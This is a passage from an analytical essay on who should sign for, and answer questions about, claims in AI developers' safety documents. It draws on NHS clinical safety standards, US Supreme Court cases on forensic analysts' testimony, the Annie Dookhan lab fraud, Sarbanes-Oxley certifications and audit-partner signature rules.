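England has a comparable arrangement for health software, including software that uses AI. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and its companion, DCB0160, applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, maintain safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer, a clinician trained in risk management, approves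 the product's safety case.

The officer must also hold a current registration with an "appropriate professional body". *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), by the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, supports this rule because it gives the officer something to lose, but finds the wording ambiguous. A British doctor might belong to both the General Medical Council, a regulator that can end a doctor's career, and the British Medical Association, a trade union. Only registration with the General Medical Council would put much pressure on an officer to read a safety case before approving it.

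Clinical training prepares the officer to judge how an error could harm a patient better than to judge whether a test would detect it. Suppose a supplier's AI tool listens to consultations and drafts the notes, but omits a drug allergy from one note in 500. A doctor can easily explain how that might kill a patient, but needs statistical knowledge to see that a test on 200 notes would have about a 67% chance of finding no such omission. The officer could ask a statistician, but would first have to realise that the test might be too small. The Military Aviation Authority repeats a similar warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but lack people who can challenge one.

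Under one set of supplier requirements in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the manufacturer submits its risk management plan, safety case report and hazard log, and a national Clinical Safety Group decides whether to authorise release. A hospital that buys the product must also do its own assessment under DCB0160, with its own clinical safety officer. This could repeat the Nimrod arrangement if the hospital relied on the national group and the group relied on the manufacturer. NHS England tries to prevent that by requiring documents good enough for the hospital to make its own informed assessment.

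Some of these safety reports are public and name the officers. The clinical safety report for the *Clinical Referral Information Standard (2019)*, which covers the information doctors send with a referral, lists Dr Neill Jones and Dr Michelle Durham among its reviewers. It includes the date of each review and a history of the drafts. Jones's review is dated 3 December 2018, the same day as version 0.5. Nine days later, the drafters incorporated comments from Durham in version 0.6, and the final version followed on 8 January. A reader with a question about a late change would do better to start with Durham. The dates do not show what either doctor checked, but they are more informative than two undated signatures.

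NHS England is now reviewing the 2018 version of DCB0129. Whitton, in *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a post for a clinical safety company, argues that the original drafters did not anticipate the challenges of AI or how the safety officer's role would develop. NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, healthcare providers and safety officers between January and July 2025, according to SCSC, a club for safety engineers. It then consulted the public from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It wants the revised standards to take account of AI and systems that depend on one another.

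Much of the recent debate has been about whether organisations follow the standards at all. 8fold Governance's *Clinical Safety Blogs* describe renewed attention to the subject in January 2026, after a study by Oskrochi and colleagues. High compliance would mean that manufacturers had appointed officers and produced the required documents, just as the Nimrod team had produced a safety case. To learn whether an officer's approval makes a safety case more accurate, researchers would have to compare approved cases with the software that patients and doctors actually use. There is little evidence of this kind.

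## Forensic reports and the right to question the analyst

Haddon-Cave questioned the people behind the Nimrod safety case only after 14 people had died. In American criminal trials, the questioning can happen before the verdict. If prosecutors want to use a laboratory report against a defendant, the defendant can usually insist on cross-examining whoever did the test, even if the judge has no doubts about the result.

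### Why a laboratory certificate is testimony

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the accused in every criminal prosecution the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him", which in practice means the right to cross-examine them. From 1980, prosecutors could avoid cross-examination by persuading a judge that an absent witness's statement was reliable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), comparing it to dispensing with a jury because the defendant is obviously guilty. Prosecutors must now bring the witness to court, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them.

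The right covers a statement only if the statement is "testimonial" (roughly, its maker expected prosecutors to use it) and the prosecution is asking the jury to believe it. The second condition was not met in *Tennessee v. Street* (1985). Street claimed that a sheriff had forced him to repeat an accomplice's confession, so the prosecution presented that confession to the jury to show how much it differed from Street's. The jurors could compare the two without believing the accomplice, so Street had no right to cross-examine him.

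The Court considered laboratory certificates five years after *Crawford*. In 2001, Boston police arrested Luis Melendez-Diaz and two other men, and later found 19 small plastic bags in the partition of the police car that took them to the station. Analysts at the state laboratory swore to three certificates in front of a notary. Each certificate listed a weight and one line of results: "The substance was found to contain: Cocaine." The prosecution did not call the analysts to testify, and the jury convicted Melendez-Diaz.

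In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that using forensic analysts' written reports without calling the analysts to testify violated the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the majority that the analysts had done on paper exactly what a witness does in court. Massachusetts objected that the analysts had accused nobody and had only reported neutral science. Scalia replied that they had proved one of the facts the prosecution needed. He also doubted their neutrality, since law enforcement agencies ran most American forensic laboratories. He cited a study of overturned convictions which found that invalid forensic testimony had contributed to 60% of them.

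At trial, Melendez-Diaz didn't know which tests the analysts had run, or whether interpreting the results took judgement or skills that the analysts might lack. Someone reading an AI safety document that said, for example, "The model gives no significant help with task X" would be in much the same position.

Massachusetts also argued that Melendez-Diaz could have summoned the analysts himself. Scalia thought this wrongly shifted the risk of an analyst failing to appear from the prosecution to the defendant. The defendant would then lose the chance to question the analyst, whereas a prosecution required to produce the analyst would lose the evidence.

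Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that cross-examination finds errors in scientific tests. He thought a new test would, and Melendez-Diaz had not asked for one although the bags were in court. Scalia conceded that there might be better ways to check a result, but replied that the Constitution guarantees cross-examination and that some tests, such as breath tests and autopsies, can't be repeated. Kennedy's objection resembles the argument that names don't matter if a developer publishes all its data. It is strong for a bag of powder, which any competent chemist can retest, but weaker for a trial of 80 people that would take months to repeat.

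### When a colleague speaks for the analyst

After *Melendez-Diaz*, a laboratory might still hope to send someone other than the original analyst to testify. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2011), an analyst named Caylor had certified that a driver's blood alcohol was above the legal limit. Caylor was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial, so the prosecution called a colleague, Razatos, who knew the machine and the procedures but had played no part in the test. New Mexico's highest court accepted this because it regarded Caylor as a "mere scrivener" who had copied down what the machine produced.

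The Supreme Court reversed, again by five votes to four. Razatos could not describe what Caylor had seen and done, or expose any mistakes or lies by Caylor. He also could not help the jury understand whether misconduct had led to Caylor's leave. The "mere scrivener" argument is close to blaming the computer, one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability.

In *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), the justices split in a way that left no clear rule. A private laboratory had sent the police a DNA profile from a rape victim's swabs, and Sandra Lambatos, a state analyst, matched it to a man named Sandy Williams. The prosecution called Lambatos to testify but nobody from the private laboratory, although she did not know whether the profile came from the victim's swabs.

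The Court upheld Williams's conviction by five votes to four. Four justices agreed with the state court that Lambatos had repeated the laboratory's finding only to explain her own opinion. The other five rejected that reasoning because they thought her opinion had no value unless the finding was true. But one of the five, Justice Clarence Thomas, voted against Williams because he considered the laboratory's report too informal to count as testimony.

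Lower courts then disagreed about whether an expert could repeat an absent analyst's findings as background to an opinion. Courts in Maine and Tennessee allowed it, while courts in California and Delaware did not. *U.S. Supreme Court Curtails Substitute Analyst Testimony* (Dixon, 2024) lists North Carolina and Arizona among the states that had generally allowed substitute analysts to testify.

The next case came from Arizona, where officers searching a property in December 2019 found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested eight items, typed up notes and signed a report. She later left the laboratory for unexplained reasons. Three weeks before the trial, the prosecution replaced her with Greggory Longoni, who had no connection with the case. In one filing, prosecutors told the court that he would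 give an independent opinion and that he was "expected to have the same conclusion".

Longoni gave his opinion on four of the items, working from Rast's records. He told the jury that the laboratory had examined Item 26 with a microscope and a chemical colour test. When the prosecutor asked whether the laboratory had run a blank, a control to check for contamination, he replied, "According to the notes, yes." He testified that, in his independent opinion, the item was a usable quantity of marijuana.

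In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan rejected the idea that Rast's notes were mere background. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Longoni concluded that Item 26 was marijuana because certain tests had given certain results.
2. He had not seen the tests, and knew about them only from what Rast had written.
3. If Rast had lied about them, his opinion would have counted for nothing.
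4. The jury could therefore credit his opinion only by accepting that Rast had written the truth.
5. The prosecution was thus using her statements for their truth, whatever label it gave them, and Smith had no chance to question her.

All nine justices voted to send the case back to Arizona, and seven endorsed this reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that Longoni had gone too far by testifying that Rast had followed the laboratory's procedures, but he thought the majority's rule was far too broad. In his view, experts can tell jurors the basis for an opinion, and a judge can instruct them to use that information only to weigh the opinion. Alito feared that experts would have to go back to answering hypothetical questions, a method courts had largely abandoned because lawyers abused it, in one instance with a question that filled 83 pages of transcript.

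Kagan's argument fits the facts of the case better than Alito's, because Longoni added nothing to Rast's results, and a juror who ignored whether they were true would have had nothing to weigh. Alito's objection would be stronger if the rule covered everything an expert reads. But Kagan noted that books, surveys and scientific studies will seldom cause difficulty, because people rarely write them for use in a prosecution. A substitute analyst can still explain how a laboratory normally works.

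Her test is also useful outside a courtroom. A reviewer who approves the invented card after reading only the analyst's summary repeats the weakness of the Nimrod sign-offs, in which each organisation trusted somebody else's check. Recounting the successes from recordings of all 80 sessions would independently check the total, though the reviewer would still depend on whoever recruited the participants and loaded the model.

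The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Rast's records were testimonial. Kagan suggested that the Arizona court ask why Rast had made each one, since an analyst may write notes merely as a reminder, and a laboratory may keep records for accreditation or quality control. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that a record's main purpose was the right test. Thomas would look at how formal and solemn a statement is. Under his approach, a laboratory that required fewer signatures might expose fewer of its staff to questioning, except when prosecutors use informality to evade the rule.

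State courts have since applied the decision. In *State v. Hall-Haught* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court held that a laboratory supervisor's testimony about a blood test run by a colleague violated the driver's right to confront that colleague.

### Who must appear when a dozen people handle a sample

A dozen people might collect, store, process and interpret one DNA sample. If the defendant has the right to question "the analyst", which of them does that mean?

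Kennedy raised the problem in 2009, using the example of an ordinary drug test involving only four people. One person prepares the sample and runs the machine, and another interprets the printout. An outside contractor has calibrated the machine, and the laboratory's director certifies that everyone followed procedure. Each of them could introduce an error, and each has vouched for part of the result. Kennedy could find no principle in the majority's opinion for choosing among them, and feared that all four would have to testify. He pointed out that having one employee sign and testify for everyone would not help, because the Court had already refused to let one witness recite another's statements.

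Scalia answered in a footnote that the prosecution does not have to call everyone who handled the evidence. It decides which steps are important enough to prove, but it has to prove them with live witnesses if the defendant objects. Gaps in the chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence and when, normally give the jury a reason to trust the evidence less but do not keep it out of court. Records of routine equipment maintenance might not count as testimony.

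The right therefore applies to statements, so contributors don't have to testify if the prosecution doesn't use anything they stated. Together, the footnote and *Smith* suggest rough answers for some of the dozen.

| Person | What the prosecution uses | Must they appear if the defendant objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who collected the swab | The officer's account of where it came from | Yes |
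| Clerk who put it in storage | Nothing | No, though the defence can point to the gap |
| Engineer who serviced the machine | A routine maintenance record | Probably not |
| Technician who extracted the DNA | A signed statement, written for the trial, about which sample it was | Yes |
| Technician who ran the machine | Rough notes written as a reminder | Perhaps not, since *Smith* leaves this open |
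| Analyst who compared the profiles | A signed report of a match | Yes |
| Director who certified everyone's work | The certification | Yes, but the director cannot stand in for the others |

The footnote did not satisfy Kennedy, who argued that the facts of a case determine which steps are crucial and that the person responsible for a crucial step will sometimes be unavailable. Three years later, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Williams*, Justice Stephen Breyer still considered the outer limits of the rule "difficult, important, and not squarely addressed" and wanted the lawyers to argue the case again. In *Smith*, the Court stopped prosecutors from solving the problem with a well-briefed substitute, but it did not define "the analyst".

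Even without a definition, Scalia's approach suggests a sensible way to question a large team. A reader who doubts the sentence about task X needs to question only the people who made the statements it depends on, rather than everyone who helped with the trial. There are only a few such statements, such as the designer's account of what counted as help and the analyst's account of what happened to the dropouts.

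### What the right costs

Kennedy also warned about the expense. The New York Times quoted him predicting that before any of a million tests reached a jury, at least one analyst would have to "board a plane" and wait in an unfamiliar courthouse to read months-old notes aloud. Scalia scoffed at the calculation.

Scalia replied that few tests reach a jury, because guilty pleas accounted for nearly 95% of American convictions. At that rate, if a laboratory's work contributed to 10,000 convictions a year, only about 500 would follow a trial. Analysts would also have to attend some trials that ended in acquittal, but in many other trials the defendant would not insist that they appear. Massachusetts prosecutors had told a court that defendants hardly ever objected to drug certificates, most likely because live testimony would not help the defense. Some states also set a deadline before trial for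 defendants to demand the analyst's testimony, and Scalia approved the simplest version of that rule.

Several states had already given defendants the same right, and the U.S. Supreme Court majority saw no sign that their courts had ground to a halt. That evidence dates from 2009 and is fairly coarse, because a laboratory could lose many working days to court appearances while the courts kept running. A better measure would be the hours that analysts spent travelling and testifying before and after the ruling. The ruling would not account for all of those hours, since Kennedy himself wrote that analysts already spent considerable time in court when defendants summoned them.

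The guilty pleas that keep the cost down have another effect, which is that in most cases nobody questions the analyst.

### Annie Dookhan's signature

The certificates in *Melendez-Diaz* came from the state laboratory where Annie Dookhan later worked as a chemist. She handled about 40,000 cases there in more than eight years, according to the Innocence Project's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court to Vacate 21,587 Drug Conviction Cases* (2017). In 2013 a court convicted her of tampering with drug tests and fabricating results.

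Dookhan had signed for her work, which helped lawyers trace it. Justia's summary of *Bridgeman v. Dist. Attorney for Suffolk Dist* (2015) describes three people who had pleaded guilty to drug offences in cases where she signed the certificates, and who wanted to challenge their convictions without risking a harsher sentence. By then, Massachusetts courts were prepared to presume misconduct in cases that relied on a certificate she had signed. Midpage's digest of *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* cites a ruling that the presumption did not help a defendant who had pleaded guilty before Dookhan signed, presumably because a certificate that did not yet exist could not have influenced the plea.

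In 2015 the state's highest court declined to dismiss all the cases together, despite arguments that handling them one by one would take too long. Prosecutors then listed more than 20,000 potentially affected defendants, according to Justia's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District*. In January 2017 the court gave prosecutors 90 days to choose which convictions to drop and which to pursue again. They could pursue a case only if they certified that they had untainted evidence, according to the ACLU's *Bridgeman et. al v. District Attorney for Suffolk County et. al*.

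Seven district attorneys listed most of the cases as ones they would be unwilling or unable to prosecute again, according to the Associated Press' *Court Formally Tosses Over 21,000 Tainted Drug Cases*. On 20 April 2017, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court announced the dismissal of 21,587 cases (*Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach*). The dismissals came more than five years after the scandal broke and covered about 90% of the roughly 24,000 cases the Boston Bar Association considered tainted.

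Dookhan's name was on the certificates, so lawyers could find her cases, but they could not tell which results she had invented. She admitted to tampering in at least two dozen cases and to fabricating results, yet she may have reported the correct drug in many of the 21,587 cases that were dismissed. Once someone turns out to be dishonest, a name helps investigators find that person's work. To check a particular result, they need the sample, or the raw data from a machine that the dishonest person did not control.

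The signatures had not prevented the fraud, because a chemist who is willing to invent a result is also willing to sign for it, unless she expects somebody to check. Scalia predicted in 2009 that the prospect of confrontation would deter fraudulent analysis. It evidently did not deter Dookhan, who worked at the laboratory before and after that ruling, though her example does not show how many other chemists it deterred. The three people in the 2015 case had pleaded guilty, so no jury heard a lawyer question Dookhan about their drugs.

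Cross-examination is also better at exposing a muddled method than at exposing a confident lie. Random retesting would have been a more direct check. If one in 20 of a chemist's results were wrong, a colleague who retested 60 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. An AI developer could likewise have someone else rerun a random selection of its evaluations without seeing the original scores.

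### An English rule for other people's tests

English civil courts let an expert rely on other people's tests if the expert discloses this. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35*, the expert's report must name who carried out each test it uses, give that person's qualifications, and state whether the expert supervised the work. Where specialists disagree, the expert must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for their own view. The expert must also state any qualification to their opinion.

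The Ministry of Justice also requires a statement of truth, in which experts confirm that they have made clear which facts are within their own knowledge. Anyone who makes a false statement without honestly believing it can face proceedings for contempt of court.

If Longoni had been an expert in an English civil claim, he could have relied on Rast's tests, but he would have had to state that she did them without his supervision, so the other side would have known straight away whom to ask about. It could also have sent Longoni written questions within 28 days of receiving his report, and his answers would have become part of the report, according to ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Part 35* (2023). If an expert doesn't answer, the court can stop the party that hired them from relying on their evidence.

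A developer could follow most of this rule in a few lines, and a reader would learn more from them than from six signatures. It might write this under the invented sentence about task X: "A contract laboratory ran this trial. Its director has done such work for ten years. None of our staff supervised the sessions. Two of the three specialists we consulted thought 80 participants were too few."

The developer could copy the wording, but readers would not gain a court's powers. A court can order a witness to attend, and can exclude the evidence if the witness stays away. The power to exclude matters more here because it gives whoever relies on a statement a reason to produce the person who made it. Someone reading a system card has neither power. Anthropic's staff answered METR's questions because the company had agreed that they would.

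A regulator or large customer could act more like a court by giving no weight to a claim unless it can question the person responsible. It would have to choose carefully which claims to ask about. Melendez-Diaz faced three certificates, but a system card may run to 200 pages and have thousands of readers, and an analyst who had to answer them all would have little time left to test models.

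## Financial reports signed by executives and auditors

The heads of American public companies must personally certify their companies' accounts every quarter, though hundreds or thousands of employees help to produce them. Congress imposed this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. These executives face a problem similar to that of an expert witness in an English civil case, who has to separate what they know themselves from what other people told them.

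### What the executives certify

Section 302 of the act applies to the chief executive and the finance chief of every company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), each officer must certify in every quarterly and annual report that:

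- they have reviewed the report;
- to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission;
- to their knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures", which should bring important information to their attention, and have evaluated how well these work;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in internal controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or other employees with a significant role in those controls.

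The words "to their knowledge" protect an officer whom a subordinate has deceived, but the FRONTIER Act would not give an AI company's verifier that protection. Even so, an officer can't rely too heavily on ignorance, because one who never hears bad news may have set up poor systems for reporting it. Officers also can't add their own doubts or qualifications, because the SEC prescribes the exact wording and forbids even trivial changes.

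Section 906 requires the same two officers to certify in a second statement that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's finances, according to vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*. This statement does not include the words "to my knowledge", but the criminal penalties still depend on what the officer knew. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the officer also acted wilfully, according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*. An officer who carelessly certifies a false report without knowing it is false commits neither offence.

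The SEC estimated that certification would add five hours of work to each annual report from a foreign company, mainly for reading the report and thinking critically about it. An executive who spent five hours on a 200-page system card would have 90 seconds for each page.

Nobody can check a multinational's accounts in five hours, so many companies use chains of sub-certification, in which division heads and their finance staff sign similar statements about their own figures before the two officers sign. The act does not require this. The SEC let companies design their own procedures and recommended only that they create a committee to decide what was important enough to disclose.

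A developer could do the same for the invented trial of task X. The analyst would certify that the counts of 12 and 9 were correct, the person who ran the test would certify which version of the model they loaded, and the approver would sign last. This comes close to claim-level attribution, though the record would normally stay inside the company.

In a chain of 20 managers who each have an independent 2% chance of missing a serious error, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of them misses it. Managers may also sign because the person below them has, as the organisations behind the Nimrod safety case did. The most valuable part of a sub-certification may be a space for exceptions. If the analyst wrote "I left out the participants who quit" there, an approver who received the form could not easily claim later that nobody had mentioned it.

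### Proving what Richard Scrushy knew

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to be charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion from 1996 to 2002. According to Fox News' *HealthSouth Founder Scrushy Acquitted on All Counts*, staff met each quarter to work out how much they had to invent to meet forecasts.

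Prosecutors seemed to have a strong case. Fifteen executives had pleaded guilty, five former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy, and one of them had secretly recorded conversations with him. Scrushy's lawyers accepted that there had been a fraud but blamed it on his aides. They argued that the aides had lied to him for years to earn promotions and raises, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated*.

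In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts. One juror told reporters that there had been fraud but no "smoking gun."

Prosecutors had to prove that Scrushy knew the figures were false when he signed, and his signature alone could not show that. The people best placed to describe what he knew had taken part in the fraud and could hope for lighter sentences if they helped convict him, so a juror could reasonably distrust them. A memo in which someone told him the figures were false would have been better evidence, but people committing fraud have good reason to avoid leaving such records.

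The verdict is weaker evidence about the certification rule itself. The jury rejected every charge, including ordinary fraud, and lawyers interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* did not think the verdict showed whether false certification was especially hard to prove. One thought a 37-page verdict form had made it hard for jurors to concentrate on that charge. A legal analyst pointed out in CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* that Scrushy also stood trial in a city full of visible reminders of his generosity.

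A civil court later reached the opposite conclusion. In 2009 an Alabama judge declared it his "firm and confident conclusion" that Scrushy had known of the fraud and taken part in it since the summer of 1996, and ordered him to pay about $2.88 billion. Legal Newsline's *HealthSouth founder loses $2.9B appeal* reported that the state's supreme court upheld the judgment. An ordinary civil claim has to be more likely true than not, whereas a criminal jury must have no reasonable doubt, so the same evidence of knowledge can support a civil judgment but not a criminal conviction.

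Courts can also order executives to repay bonuses without deciding what they knew. In 2006 a judge ordered Scrushy to repay about $47.8 million in bonuses because HealthSouth had not met the targets that triggered them. The judge held that Scrushy's knowledge was "immaterial", according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO ordered to repay $48 million in shareholder lawsuit* (2006). Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley similarly lets the SEC recover bonuses from the chief executive and finance chief when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the misconduct need not be the officers' own.

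A rule like this gives an approver a reason to look for errors, since they would lose the bonus even if they hadn't known about them. It could also make the approver resist corrections. An AI company that tied an executive's pay to the accuracy of its system cards would need someone else to decide when a card was wrong.

Weston Smith, HealthSouth's finance chief in 2002, testified that he had planned to resign rather than sign false statements under the new law, but that Scrushy talked him into signing by describing plans to end the fraud. Seven months later Smith became the first HealthSouth executive to plead guilty. He received 27 months in prison, the harshest sentence in the case up to that point, according to JURIST's *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* (2005). Smith testified under a plea deal, so his account may favour him. If it is true,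 certification and its threat of prison made him consider refusing but did not give him enough support to do it.

### Naming the audit partner

Public companies also need an independent auditor's opinion on their accounts. An audit firm issues the opinion, but one person, the engagement partner, leads the work. Some countries have long required partners to sign their own names. Others introduced the requirement recently enough for researchers to compare audits from before and after the change. These comparisons are among the most direct evidence on whether naming a responsible person improves a document.

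Audit quality is hard to observe, so researchers look for signs of it in the accounts. A common sign is the size of "discretionary accruals", the part of a company's profit that its circumstances don't explain and that depends on its own judgements, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Unusually large discretionary accruals can mean that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor let them.

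*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) studied a United Kingdom rule that required partners to sign audit reports for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. It compared the same companies in the year before the rule and the year after, using companies in the United States and other European countries as controls. After the rule, discretionary accruals fell, fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and audit fees rose.

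Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, examined a similar rule in the Netherlands, which had no tradition of personal signatures. They compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and with audits in the UK, which had not introduced its own rule at the same time. They found no substantial change on several measures, and their statistical tests suggested that they would have detected one large enough to matter economically.

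American audit firms spent years fighting a rule that would have made the partner in charge of an audit sign the report in their own name. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, first suggested the rule in 2009. The firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations and answered to regulators, that personal liability would lead to unnecessary checks, and that a single name would give a false impression of a team's work. The board settled for having the firm name the partner on a separate document, Form AP. The partner still signs only the firm's name on the audit report. For reports issued on or after 31 January 2017, the firm must file the form within 35 days of the report first appearing in an SEC filing.

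In an early study, *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) found that audit quality and fees rose in the rule's first year and that firms finished their audits faster.

*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the rule had caused the improvement. Chan Li had also co-written the British study. The researchers first compared 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure, before and after the rule, and also found lower discretionary accruals. They then added two control groups. One was large companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put the recording or transcript online. The other was companies whose auditors had signed in the seven months before the rule took effect.

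The control groups help us estimate how much errors would have fallen without the rule. Suppose serious errors fall from 10% of accounts to 8% at companies whose partners' names become public for the first time, and from 10% to 8.5% at companies whose partners' names were already public. Then 1.5 points of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, and we can credit the rule with only half a point.

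Using the control groups, Cunningham and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news. Nine independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time at the usual 5% threshold, but this result appeared against both control groups, so it is a little harder to dismiss. Fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had disclosed early, but not significantly compared with the other control group.

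The study could not rule out a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in discretionary accruals, relative to early disclosers, ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The British study found a fall of 0.041 on the same scale. If Form AP helped, it probably helped much less than the British signature requirement seemed to.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about method. Burke and colleagues compared each company with itself a year earlier, so anything else that changed between 2016 and 2017 could have produced their result. The British study used foreign companies as controls, but its first signed reports came soon after the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Foreign companies are a good control only if the crisis affected them in the same way as British ones.

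The rules also differed in that British partners had to sign the audit report, while American partners were named in a separate form. Steven Harris, a member of the PCAOB, had wanted partners to sign the report, "as opposed to simply being identified in a newly developed form". An investors' group agreed that a separate form might not create the same sense of accountability. This could explain why the American rule achieved less than the British one, but it can't explain the Dutch result, because Dutch partners had to sign too.

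Less evidence exists than one might expect that physically signing a document changes behaviour. A well-known paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The researchers failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after others found signs of fabricated data in one of its experiments. Even a sound result would have been only indirect evidence on whether people should have to sign, because the paper studied where on the form they signed.

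Differences between legal systems may also matter. American partners already faced a greater threat of lawsuits than British ones, and inspections and personal sanctions from the PCAOB, so having their names published on a website may not have made them much more careful.

Naming one partner could even weaken other checks. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market*, a theoretical paper, argues that partners who share a firm's reputation have a reason to monitor one another's audits, and that the others have less to lose once the public can blame one of them. It suggests different incentives inside the firm, monitoring by regulators, or higher fees as remedies. Similarly, the reviewer of the invented card might read it less carefully if only the analyst's name would appear on it.

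Naming the partner responsible for an audit can be useful even if it doesn't make the partner more careful. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) found that more financial analysts followed British companies after the signature rule, compared with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands. In Australia, which has required partners' names since the 1970s, researchers used the names to look for conflicts of interest among partners who earned much of their income from clients with directors in common. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2017), such a partner had about a 3.3% chance of publicly doubting a company's survival, compared with 7.3% for a partner without that dependence. The pattern does not prove that any one partner gave in to a client, but researchers could not have looked for it if the reports had carried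 only the firms' names.

### When having to explain helps

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological experiments on people who expected to justify their judgements to others. It treats being identifiable, expecting evaluation and having to give reasons as separate parts of accountability. Form AP makes an audit partner identifiable, but an investor cannot use it to make the partner give reasons.

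The review found that accountability sometimes improved judgement, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made it worse. It was most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically when they knew about it before forming an opinion. It also helped if they did not know their audience's views, and if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how they reached their judgement than about how it turned out.

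The timing of accountability made a clear difference in an experiment Tetlock published in 1983. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their judgement gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. Participants who learned before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this mistake, but telling people after they had read the evidence did not help.

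When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards that view, which saves them the effort of working out their own. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments that they were right. Extra effort doesn't supply knowledge that a person lacks, and it can be misdirected. Lerner and Tetlock described experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information, perhaps because they wanted to take everything into account.

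The table applies these findings to the analyst on the trial of task X.

| | More likely to produce careful thought | More likely to produce conformity or self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| When the analyst learns that someone will ask questions | Before seeing the data | After the card is public |
| What the analyst knows of the questioner's views | Nothing | The questioner wants to release the model |
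| What the questioner asks | "How did you treat the people who dropped out?" | "Did you get it right?" |
| Who asks | A statistician whose job is to check the trial | A manager who cannot follow the method |

A company that looks for someone to sign a card after finishing it is asking too late, because the signatory's easiest course is then to defend the existing text. A developer could instead tell the analyst at the outset that an independent statistician would go through the method with them, which might help even if the public never learned either name. Most of the experiments involved short tasks and participants with little at stake, often students, so the effects on experienced professionals could be larger or smaller.

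### Senior managers at British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and now covers most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce it.

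Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which specifies the parts of the business they answer for. The firm submits it to the regulator when applying for the person's approval and updates it when the job changes significantly. The largest firms must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. Regulators use the documents to find gaps before something goes wrong. The public can look up who holds which senior post but doesn't normally see the statements.

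If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against a manager by showing that:

1. the firm broke the rule;
2. the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time;
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

The regulator has to prove that a manager did not take reasonable steps. An earlier plan would have made managers prove that they did, but the government dropped it before the regime began. The regulator's task is still much easier than that of Scrushy's prosecutors, because a manager who knew nothing may be at fault for not having asked.

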